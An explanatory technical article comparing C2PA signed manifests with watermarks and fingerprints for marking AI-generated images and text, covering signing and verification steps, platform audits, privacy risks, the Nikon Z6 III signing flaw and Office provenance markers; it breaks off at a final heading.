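# Marking AI-Generated Content: Signed Metadata (C2PA) Compared with Watermarks in Text

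## Two ways to mark machine-made content

Companies that offer generative AI have begun to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it later. One method attaches a signed record to a file, stating which tool made it. The other puts a pattern, called a watermark, into the content itself. A text watermark steers the model's choice of words so slightly that a reader doesn't notice, but a computer with the right secret value can find the pattern. Both methods supply provenance, which is information about where content came from, how someone made it and how it has changed. The European Union has required providers to mark AI output since August 2026, which is the main reason text watermarks have moved from research papers into ordinary chatbots.

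A user might ask a chatbot for a picture and a paragraph, then post the picture file on a website and paste the paragraph into an email. The picture can carry both kinds of mark. OpenAI, for example, attaches a signed record to the images that ChatGPT makes and also hides a watermark in the pixels, using Google's SynthID technology. OpenAI acknowledges that uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all strip or break the record. The watermark may survive some of these. Pasting the paragraph copies its characters but not any file they came from, so a watermark in the words is normally the only mark that can reach the email. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the same split for Claude, whose text watermark travels with copied text.

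The chance of finding that pattern in the email depends a good deal on length. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector recognises about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). That figure is for a target false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector should wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. At 400 tokens it recognises about 95% of marked passages, at least for unedited writing on psychology. A three-sentence paragraph is well short of either length, so its mark could easily go unnoticed.

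### Records, signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

Metadata is data stored with a file but separate from what the reader sees, such as the date and camera model that a phone saves inside a photograph. Anyone with editing software can change ordinary metadata, so a trustworthy record needs two cryptographic tools. A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from the exact bytes of a file. If someone changes one pixel of a photo and saves it, the new file's hash will look nothing like the old one. A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from some data with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A phone checks a signature before installing a software update to confirm that the update came from the manufacturer.

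Software computes the hash of a picture, stores it in a small record with statements about the picture's origin, and signs the record. If someone later changes the picture or the statements, verification fails. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes the open standard that most of the industry uses for this. C2PA's technical term for the signed record is "manifest", and its public name is "Content Credential".

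A watermark is embedded in the content itself. For example, a program can shift the colours of an image by amounts too small for the eye to see but large enough for a detector to find. Digital watermarks took off in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the internet made music easy to pirate, according to *What does it mean to put a ‘watermark’ on AI text?* (Kaur, 2026). A fingerprint is a value that a program computes from the content, without changing it, and keeps in a database to match similar content later. A video site can use one to recognise a copyrighted song in the background of an upload. A good fingerprint stays nearly the same when the content changes a little, whereas a cryptographic hash must change substantially.

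Instead of using a watermark, a provider could store everything its model writes and search the store when someone asks about a passage. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed two difficulties with this in his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The provider would have to answer questions about a text without revealing how other people had used the model. A match would also sometimes be weak evidence that the model wrote the passage, because anyone listing the first hundred prime numbers, for example, would produce the same text. Aaronson still thought that high-stakes cases, such as those involving the police, might call for a database. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, similarly treats such logging as a possible supplement to watermarks and metadata.

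### Why some text has room for a watermark and some has none

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Ordinarily, the software running the model then uses a random number to choose one token according to those probabilities. For example, after "The weather today was cold and" (a phrase from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026), "sugary" is very unlikely, while "overcast" and "grey" are both likely.

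A text watermark replaces that random draw with a value computed from a secret key and the last few words. The result still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words fit. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at some arbitrary point, instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knew pi and had a list of all the moves could tell afterwards where they came from.

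The method needs real choices to work on, and entropy measures how much choice there is. For a step at which the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A choice between two tokens at 50% each has exactly 1 bit of entropy. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. About twelve of these lopsided steps have as much entropy as one even step, and a step with only one possible token has none. Aaronson proved an upper limit, which depends on the average entropy per token, on how many tokens a detector needs for a given level of confidence.

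How well a text can be watermarked depends as much on its subject as on its length. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs (2025)* shows that some answers leave no wording for a watermark to change, using the example of a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying, where the best answer is "To be, or not to be". Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, roughly ranks texts by difficulty: a children's story is easy to watermark, code and mathematics homework are harder, and a copy of the Declaration of Independence is impossible. Proofreading is difficult for a different reason, because if Claude corrects only the commas in a person's essay, only those few corrections can carry the watermark.

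A program has far more room to hide a signal in pictures and sound than in text. An image holds a lot of detail that nobody looks at closely, whereas text, as Srinivasan points out, contains only what people read. This is one of two reasons text is harder to label than an image. The other, as with the email, is that people move text around without its file.

### A signed statement and a statistical clue

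The check on a signed record is exact. It passes only if the signature matches the record and the hash matches the file. A pass establishes that a particular signer made the statements in the record about this file, and that nobody has altered the record or the file since. The statements can cover the tool, the time and the history of edits.

Signed metadata can be false, since a signature still verifies if the signer enters a false date. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) therefore seems to go too far in saying that the signature can give assurance that the signed information is accurate. The signature gives the reader someone to hold accountable for the information, which is useful mainly if the signer has a reputation to lose.

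A text watermark gives weaker evidence. Xiang Li, the first author of the paper behind OpenAI's watermark, gave a simplified example in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In his example, a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over keys is still 50%. Whoever holds the key in use knows which word it favours at each such step and can count how often the favoured word appears.

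If a passage contains 100 even choices of this sort, unmarked text will use the favoured word about 50 times and marked text about 70. Unmarked text reaches 70 or more by chance only about once in 25,000 passages, so a count of 70 is strong evidence of a watermark. With only 10 choices, marked text will use the favoured word about 7 times, but unmarked text will do so 7 or more times in about one passage in six, so the same proportion provides almost no evidence. Detectors commonly report this probability as a p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least that strong in text without the watermark.

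Even a very small p-value shows only that one provider's model probably chose many of the words. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a novelist writes a chapter in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the whole English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the story is the novelist's. A test with Anthropic's key also cannot show whether another company's model produced the text, because other companies use their own keys.

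The two marks also differ in who can check them. Any C2PA-aware program can verify a signature, because verification uses a public key. Current watermark detectors need a key that providers keep secret. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people who receive Claude's text cannot test it. Anthropic currently offers watermark detection to regulators, news organisations, researchers and certain other bodies, while anyone can use its free checker for files.

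Susser and colleagues observe that a signature should break when someone edits the document, whereas an AI watermark should survive the edit. Puccetti describes signed metadata as fully reliable, in the sense that an outsider cannot forge it, but easy to remove. A robust watermark is harder to remove, but it is also easier to abuse because it survives edits. An attacker can change a few words in a marked passage to make it defamatory, and the watermark will still point to the provider, whose model never wrote the defamatory version. This is one form of forged mark, a mark that makes content appear to come from a source that did not produce it.

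Neither method shows whether content is true. A picture with a valid signature from an image generator may show a flood that never happened, and a watermarked paragraph about the boiling point of water may be entirely correct. A missing mark is no more informative, because the content may come from an older model or a provider that does not mark its output, or someone may have stripped the record or reworded the text. Susser and colleagues argue that a missing signature would be grounds for suspicion only if people attached records to nearly everything, including photographs and writing by humans, and such wide use is a long way off.

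### Detectors that guess from style

AI detectors, which a teacher or editor might run on a suspicious essay, are a different sort of tool. Products such as Pangram have no access to any provider's key and look for habits of phrasing instead. Anthropic mentions two that AI models are prone to, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". In the Axios interview *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson named "delve", bulleted lists and tidy concluding paragraphs as signs of AI writing, and warned that such signs could become harder to spot as models improve.

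One structural reason to share that worry is that developers train models to produce text that resembles human writing, while a style detector depends on the remaining differences. Susser and colleagues call this relationship adversarial. With a watermark, the provider cooperates by planting a signal for the detector to find. The watermark's pattern comes from a secret key that has nothing to do with how people write, so a well-designed test can have a calculable false-positive rate. The makers of a style detector have to estimate that rate from samples of human writing, and the actual rate may be much higher for a person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. Information Age reported that OpenAI shelved its own style-based classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

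Style detectors still have one advantage: they don't need developers' cooperation. They can examine text from models whose developers add no watermark, including models that people download and run themselves. But the bar for acting on any of these results should be high. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false-positive rate is good enough for schools. At that rate, a detector would flag about ten of every 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

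### Where the two methods came from

The signed record grew out of work on news and photography. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, merging technical work from two earlier projects (C2PA, 2021). Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which aimed to give creators a way to claim their work, and Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which dealt with disinformation in news. C2PA released a draft specification in September 2021 and announced the finished version a few months later (C2PA, 2022). The original purpose was to show where media came from, starting with the camera. Companies such as OpenAI later adopted the same format to label the output of image generators.

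Text watermarking for language models has a shorter history. Aaronson proposed a keyed method in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the "green-list" method, which uses the preceding text to choose a set of favoured words at each step and makes the model more likely to use them. Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, after a trial on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. OpenAI moved more slowly. In late 2025, Aaronson said in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company had feared customers would dislike watermarks and leave for a competitor. OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still described text watermarking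 and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

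## How to sign an image or document file

Suppose an image generator has made a PNG of a lighthouse, and the company that runs it wants to attach a Content Credential before the user downloads the file. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, January 2026) describes the procedure. Version 2.4 has since come out, and anyone building a signing tool should check the details against it.

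### Writing and signing the manifest

The company's software first writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. The most important assertion lists the actions that produced the file. In an ordinary manifest, this list must include either "created", for a new picture, or "opened", for an edited one. Alongside the action, the software can record its own name and a source type, which is a standard code for how the content was made. C2PA's implementation guidance uses the code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for AI output. This code labels the lighthouse picture as machine-made, and the rest of the manifest ties the label to the picture and to a signer.

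Other assertions might hold a thumbnail, a location or a caption. The software sorts all the assertions into two lists. C2PA attributes everything in the "created" list to the signer. The "gathered" list holds information from elsewhere, such as a caption the user typed, which the signer doesn't vouch for.

Next, the software hashes the picture and stores the result in a separate assertion called the hard binding. A PNG file is a sequence of blocks, and C2PA recommends hashing it block by block. The hash has to leave out the manifest because the software hasn't finished writing it. In a JPEG file, the manifest comes before the image data, so its length affects where the data begins. Signing tools handle this by reserving space (C2PA suggests starting with 25 kilobytes of padding for the signature) and filling in the real values afterwards.

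The hash can also leave out ordinary metadata, such as the caption fields that photo agencies use. This lets an agency correct a caption without breaking the hash, but anyone else can also change the caption unnoticed. C2PA advises signers to include this metadata in the hash where possible, and a checking program will report any additional parts of the file that the hash leaves out.

The software then lists each assertion with its hash in a short structure called a claim, and signs only the claim. This one signature covers every assertion through its hash, and it covers the picture because one of the assertions contains the picture's hash. If someone alters the source type, its assertion no longer matches the hash in the claim. If they update the claim to match, the signature check fails.

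The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the signing key. C2PA (2025) chose X.509 certificates, which websites also use for encrypted connections, because it preferred established standards to new ones. The signing software includes the signer's certificate and those of any intermediate authorities. It leaves out the certificate of the authority at the top of the chain because the checking program should already have it.

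Certificates expire, and a manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. To avoid this, the software can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that returns a signed statement of the time. A program checking the lighthouse picture in 2036 can then confirm that the signature existed in 2026, while the certificate was still valid. A camera with no internet connection can record the time from its own clock, but C2PA doesn't accept that as evidence that the certificate was valid. Someone can add a time-stamp from an authority later with an update manifest, which adds information without changing the picture. An online service has little reason to skip the time-stamp when it signs the file.

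Finally, the software embeds the manifest in the file or stores it on a server. An embedded manifest travels with the file and works offline, so it is the natural choice for the lighthouse. If the manifest is remote, the file or the website serving the file usually provides a link to it. Some formats, such as BMP, have nowhere to put a manifest and need a remote one. A remote manifest also suits a file that nobody should alter, such as a picture already in an archive, or an icon so small that the manifest would be larger than the icon itself. If the server goes offline, though, a checking program can report only that the manifest is inaccessible. The server's operator may also be able to see who is checking which file.

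PDF files and the ZIP-based formats behind Word documents and e-books can hold manifests in much the same way. PDF needs special rules because PDF software can append changes to the end of a file instead of rewriting it. Each round of changes may have its own set of manifests, and the earlier sets still count. If a single round contains two sets, the checking program must ignore both.

### Recording earlier versions

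Say the user opens the lighthouse image in an editor that supports C2PA and pastes in a boat from a photograph. The editor treats both source files as ingredients. It checks their manifests, copies them into the new file and writes an assertion for each ingredient, marking the lighthouse as the parent and the photograph as a component. Then it hashes the new picture and signs a new manifest, which becomes the active one. If the photograph has ingredients of its own, the editor copies their records too. C2PA's explainer compares the resulting history to a family tree. Anyone who reads it can see that a trained model made the lighthouse, even though a person assembled the final picture.

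The new file doesn't normally contain the original picture of the lighthouse, so nobody can recompute that picture's hash from the new file. Later checks have to rely on the editor's signed record that the hash matched when the user opened the original. A long history is therefore only as reliable as the programs that recorded each step.

The list of actions can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the crop is never listed. According to the explainer, whoever signs the next manifest implicitly vouches for the crop. That seems to assume too much when the signer is a program that signs automatically, with no information about what the user cut out. More usefully, the specification requires the second program to record the result of checking the old manifest, so if that manifest is still in the file, the failed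 hash becomes part of the history.

### Checking the file

A checking program looks for a manifest inside the file and, if it finds none, at any remote address. It then examines the active manifest. C2PA doesn't prescribe one overall order, but the main checks are these:

1. The program uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that the signature matches the claim.
2. It follows the chain of certificates from the signer up to an authority that it already trusts. It also looks for evidence that an authority has revoked a certificate, for example because someone stole the key.
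3. It confirms that a trusted authority issued the time-stamp and that the signer's certificate was in date at that time. If there is no usable time-stamp, the program goes by today's date.
4. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim, then hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding.

The program also checks the manifests of any ingredients, except for their picture hashes. It rejects a manifest that contains an assertion not listed in the claim, which stops anyone from adding a statement to a signed record.

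The second check depends on which certificate authorities the program trusts. C2PA maintains a list of them, the C2PA Trust List, which every checking program has to include. These authorities issue certificates for hardware and software, so the signer a user sees is normally a product or the company behind it, rather than a person.

For the lighthouse, a certificate from one of these authorities is the best choice, because strangers will check the picture with ordinary tools. A company can also use a certificate from another authority, or one it issued itself, if the recipients agree to add it to their own programs. That might suit an insurer whose assessors send it signed photographs of damaged cars. The insurer wouldn't have to depend on a listed authority, but anyone outside the arrangement would see the signer marked as untrusted.

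Two programs may give different results for the same self-signed picture, because the specification isn't entirely consistent about untrusted signers. Its definitions allow a manifest to be "valid" without being "trusted", but its validation steps require a program to reject a claim if the certificate doesn't lead to a trusted authority.

### What happens when one pixel changes

Now someone opens the signed lighthouse in an old paint program that doesn't support C2PA, changes one pixel from grey to white and saves the file. The program may discard data that it doesn't recognise, in which case the manifest disappears and a later check finds no Content Credential at all. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against complete removal. If the paint program keeps the manifest, the checks come out like this:

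| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes | The claim is the same as before |
| Certificate | Passes | It still leads to a trusted authority |
| Time-stamp | Passes | It covers the signature, which hasn't changed |
| Hashes of the assertions | Pass | The statements are the same as before |
| Hash of the picture | Fails | The image data differs from the data that the company hashed |

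The checking program rejects the manifest with the code "assertion.boxesHash.mismatch". C2PA advises against displaying the contents of a failed manifest. A program that displays them anyway must warn that the manifest isn't valid and that nobody should attribute its statements to the signer. Depending on the program, the user might therefore see a warning or no label at all. In both cases, a picture in which a model made every pixel but one has lost its verified AI label.

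The failure code would be the same if someone had replaced the lighthouse with a burning building. A failed hash check doesn't prove that anyone edited the picture, because the check would also fail if the program had found the wrong manifest. Resaving the file in another program can also make the check fail without changing any pixels, because that program may compress the same picture into different bytes.

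### How much to disclose

A company that labels AI pictures can keep its manifests short. The name of the software, the source type, the hash and a time-stamp are enough, without the user's name or prompt. Photographers have a harder choice, because the time, place and camera details that make a photograph better evidence can also lead someone to the person who took it. If a photographer crops a bystander out of a picture, a thumbnail of the earlier version in the manifest may still show the bystander's face.

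*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, examines seven scenarios in which someone misuses provenance records. The risks include exposing people's identities and building profiles of their behaviour. According to Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, WITNESS considers journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers the most exposed. Each signed file they publish can add to a profile. Viewers are also at risk, because checking a file can leave a trace of who looked at it. C2PA's specification makes the online query about revoked certificates optional because the query can reveal which file someone is checking.

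Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, gives two examples of people who need protection. One is a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to disclose only an affiliation with a news agency. The agency would also prefer not to be able to identify the photographer, so that nobody can force it to. The other is a confidential source who sends a signed video to a news organisation, which wants to share it without revealing who sent it. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* demonstrates how poor implementation in a newsroom can accidentally disclose sensitive details. Exposing a journalist's location can put them in physical danger.

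C2PA's core specification doesn't deal with personal identity. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed the fields that identified people. Someone who wants credit can add a separate identity assertion, which documents a named person's or organisation's connection to the file. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* specification defines the format.

C2PA also allows redaction, in which a later signer removes assertions from an ingredient's manifest. In the explainer's example, a human rights defender films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights organisation, which removes the information about the defender. The record still verifies, which improves the footage's chances in court. The new claim lists what the organisation removed, so a checking program doesn't treat the missing assertion as tampering. The list also shows what type of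 information is missing. Nobody may redact the list of actions or the hard binding, since a reader needs those to judge the file's history and integrity.

These measures only partly answer the objection. A record can identify someone without containing a name. If a camera has its own certificate, every picture it signs carries that certificate, so a single picture published under the photographer's name can link them to all the others. Redacting the personal details leaves the certificate in place, because the old signature can't be checked without it. In the explainer's example, redaction also happens only after the defender has sent the full record, so anyone who intercepts the message or seizes the camera can read it.

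Some of these problems have workarounds, each with a drawback. The news organisation in Paquin's example could discard the source's manifest and sign the video itself. That would protect the source, but viewers would have to trust the organisation about where the video came from. A news agency could give all its photographers the same certificate and key to hide who took each picture, but a thief who extracted the key from one camera could sign as the agency. Someone whose safety depends on anonymity is probably safest not signing at all.

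### False records with genuine signatures

The signing software fills in the source type, so a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the source type is true. The Content Authenticity Initiative (2026) offers a free signing tool that lets users sign a file as a new creation and choose its source type. A user can therefore label an AI picture as a camera photograph, or a photograph as AI output. The main obstacle is the trust list, since a person running the tool at home is unlikely to have a certificate from a listed authority. Someone who can trick a trusted device into signing for them avoids this obstacle.

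On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III sign photographs. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would also sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the method. Horshack took a memory card with a raw image file from a camera that couldn't sign and put it into a Z6 III that could. He then used the multiple exposure mode, which merges two shots into one picture. He selected the other camera's file as the first shot and took the second with the lens cap on, so it came out black. The Z6 III signed the result, and the picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker.

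Horshack's first picture was a photograph of a screen, but he soon found a method that didn't need a screen. He wrote a program that converted ordinary image files into Nikon's raw format and used it on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera signed an exact digital copy of this picture too. Horshack didn't have to break the encryption or steal a key. The signature, certificate and hash were all genuine, but the camera had failed to check where the first exposure came from.

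Nikon responded to the flaw by suspending the service, but PetaPixel notes that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon then told registered users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported the revocation. This was a blunt remedy because photographers had signed real pictures with the same certificates.

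Revocation also works only if checking programs look for it. Under C2PA's rules, a program may skip the online query and report an informational note instead of a failure. If the manifest contains a trusted time-stamp and a stored reply from the authority that the certificate was good, a program may accept that reply without a new query. In the Nikon case, heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites were still accepting the false pictures.

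Golaszewski (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The Nikon case supports that advice for photographs offered as proof, including the court evidence in C2PA's own example. The risk is lower for the lighthouse picture, because an AI company has little to gain from falsely labelling a picture as AI-generated. But someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could run it through a trusted AI editor, ask for a tiny change and have the editor sign the result. The manifest would correctly record that the editor used AI, and a careless viewer might conclude that the whole scene was invented.

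## How to keep the signed record with a file that is shared and edited

The image generator saves the lighthouse picture as a PNG file with a valid manifest inside. Most of what people then do with a picture online either removes the manifest or breaks its link to the image data. Plain copying keeps every byte the same, so the manifest still verifies if the user moves the file to a memory stick or sends it as an attachment that the mail program doesn't alter.

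### From the download to the screenshot

Whether a saved file has a manifest can depend on how the user downloads it. The Decoder tested this with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button produced a file with its Content Credentials intact, but right-clicking the video and choosing "Save as" produced one without them, probably because the web page plays a separate copy that never had a manifest.

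A file can also lose its signed record when it is uploaded. Social media sites rarely show the exact file they receive. Their software makes new copies in other sizes and qualities, and C2PA acknowledges that such software routinely removes or corrupts metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that most upload paths strip the record.

Recompressing an image invalidates the signed record even if the manifest stays in the file, because the new image data doesn't match the hash. The software can avoid this only if it supports C2PA and signs a new manifest for the smaller copy, as an editing program would. Some companies that deliver web pages have started to help with this, including Cloudflare, which added support for Content Credentials across its network in early 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the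 Internet* (2025).

Converting the lighthouse image from PNG to JPEG has the same effect. The converter decodes the PNG into pixels and writes a new file from them, usually without the manifest. Copying the old manifest across wouldn't help, because its hash covers the PNG's data, so the converter would have to sign a new one.

A screenshot always loses the manifest because it saves only the pixels on the screen to a new file. A watermark in those pixels is more likely to survive.

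### What platforms did with marked files

A platform can read a file's manifest on arrival, show viewers a label and still delete the manifest, so an audit has to check for both the label and the manifest. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested both with one Sora video, which carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI. The newspaper posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open.

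Larger audits have mostly checked whether platforms label AI content. In autumn 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tools in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They made 17 files, including eight videos, with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. Only the videos went to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

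| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled in the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 files |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 files |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 files |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 files |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot, but the two audits used different files and the second was small. Whether a platform labels a file also depends heavily on which tool made it. In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video it received. TikTok labelled neither of its two OpenAI files, although both carried C2PA manifests, which TikTok says it reads. Only the files from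 Google's Gemini got a label on every platform.

Some files have no signed record to keep because the generator never added one. Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. A platform's label doesn't prove that a file has a manifest. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of the files from the tool Luma, though those files carried only a visible watermark. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, which may explain its label.

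Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, but those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers detect had survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a C2PA record of its own label to the download. Someone who saves a video from TikTok may therefore have a manifest showing that TikTok labelled it, but not the one the generator signed.

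In all of these tests, the people uploading the files wanted the platforms to find the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 ordinary posts by hand. Searches on subjects such as war and disasters turned up 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated or manipulated scenes that could pass for genuine. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Some people who posted the others may have removed the marks or used tools that don't add any.

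### Finding a lost manifest again

A provider can store a copy of each manifest online and give the picture itself a means of finding it. C2PA calls this link a soft binding, and it can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. For the lighthouse, the process would go like this:

1. The company's software hides a unique identifier in the pixels as a watermark. It can also compute a fingerprint of the picture.
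2. It writes the soft binding into the manifest, hashes the watermarked picture and signs. It then puts a copy of the manifest in a manifest repository, which is a database that checking programs can search.
3. A social media site shrinks the picture and discards the embedded manifest.
4. A viewer's checking program reads the identifier from the pixels and sends it to the repository, which returns the stored manifest.
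5. The program verifies the signature. It then computes a fingerprint of the viewer's copy and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they don't match, someone has either altered the picture substantially or copied the watermark onto a different one.
6. Finally, the program hashes the viewer's copy and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

How much a recovered manifest can prove depends on whether its hash matches the file. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), examined 60 possible combinations of results from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. Only 20 of them justify high confidence. In all 20, either the file contains a valid manifest with a matching hash, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

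Shrinking the lighthouse picture changed its data, so it doesn't meet this standard. The recovered manifest shows that the company signed a very similar picture, but it can't show that this copy is unedited. A hash could still match if a program had deleted only the manifest.

Young and colleagues suggest that public checking tools should show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate weaker ones. Showing only the strong results would hide the recovered manifest for most copies on social media, where people are most likely to need it. For an AI label, it seems better to show the weaker result next to a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can compare the thumbnail with the copy. News photographs need more caution because a small edit can change what a picture appears to prove.

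If a picture has no watermark, the program can search the repository by fingerprint instead. This is less reliable because a fingerprint keeps only a rough outline of the picture, and different pictures can share one. For example, two photographers standing side by side at a press conference might take almost identical photographs, each with its own manifest. C2PA recommends that a person review any match found this way, so the repository has to store thumbnails as well as fingerprints. Video may need a fingerprint for every frame and others for the sound. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints are useful to investigators but can't provide high confidence.

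C2PA gives an example of such an investigation. A citizen journalist films civil unrest, signs the video and stores the manifest in a repository run by news organisations. Years later, someone replaces the manifest in the file with a new one and presents the video as recent. A news producer who suspects this can search by fingerprint, find the original manifest and see that its timestamp is earlier.

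This depends on somebody maintaining the repository for as long as people might want to check the pictures. If the operator closes it or deletes the records, a program can still read the identifier in the watermark but can't use it to find the record. The industry hasn't settled who should maintain these repositories, and Young and colleagues call for research into both central and decentralised stores. C2PA recommends that operators let creators remove manifests or decide which ones the public can search, since a manifest made for a company's internal catalogue may contain details that shouldn't be public.

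Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed image and audio watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. A public detector can make removal easier, because an attacker can keep editing a picture until the detector finds no watermark. No robust watermark exists yet for plain black-and-white images, such as scanned line drawings.

A provider can also use a watermark without a repository. OpenAI has a public checker for images and audio that looks for C2PA metadata and for SynthID watermarks from OpenAI's own tools. If the metadata is missing, the watermark can still identify OpenAI as the source. It can't supply the editing history that a recovered manifest would contain, but a company that only wants to label its AI output may not need that history.

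### Why Office documents need another mark

A picture is usually edited in a few separate steps, but a shared Word document may change every few seconds while several people type. Each save alters the file, so the hash in an earlier manifest stops matching. Although Office could in principle sign a new manifest after every save, C2PA advises signing as rarely as possible, at events such as creation or export, because each signature takes computation and may require a connection to an online service.

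According to Microsoft's (2026) documentation dated 30 November, the Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that its AI assistant, Copilot, creates can carry C2PA manifests. But the current standard doesn't yet support editing and co-authoring in Office, so a manifest may disappear once people start working on the document.

Office therefore adds a second mark, the Office provenance marker, to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The marker is a globally unique identifier (GUID), a long code that software uses to label something. An Office file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, mostly XML, and one of them holds only the GUID. Office keeps the GUID there while people edit, save and co-author the document. Changing the text can't invalidate the GUID, because it doesn't depend on a hash of the document.

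Suppose an analyst writes a 40-page report and asks Copilot to rewrite one sentence. The report gets the same marker as one that Copilot wrote entirely. According to Microsoft, the marker indicates that AI helped to create or edit the file or something in it. A reader can't tell from it which sentences came from Copilot, how many there were, or who is responsible for the text.

The marker may indicate even less than that, because Microsoft describes it inconsistently. In one passage, Microsoft says that Office adds the marker when someone creates or edits a file in a version of Office "that has AI capabilities", which could include a document whose author never used Copilot. Elsewhere on the same page, it limits the marker to files made with Copilot's help. A teacher or employer shouldn't rely on the marker as evidence that a particular person used AI.

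The marker also appears to be unsigned, since Microsoft describes the C2PA record as digitally signed but the marker only as metadata. Without a signature, anyone who can open a ZIP archive could delete the marker or copy it into another document. It can also be lost by accident if someone converts the file or saves it in a program that doesn't preserve the metadata. Text copied out of the document doesn't carry the marker, so Microsoft relies on a watermark in the words for that case.

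### What a missing record means

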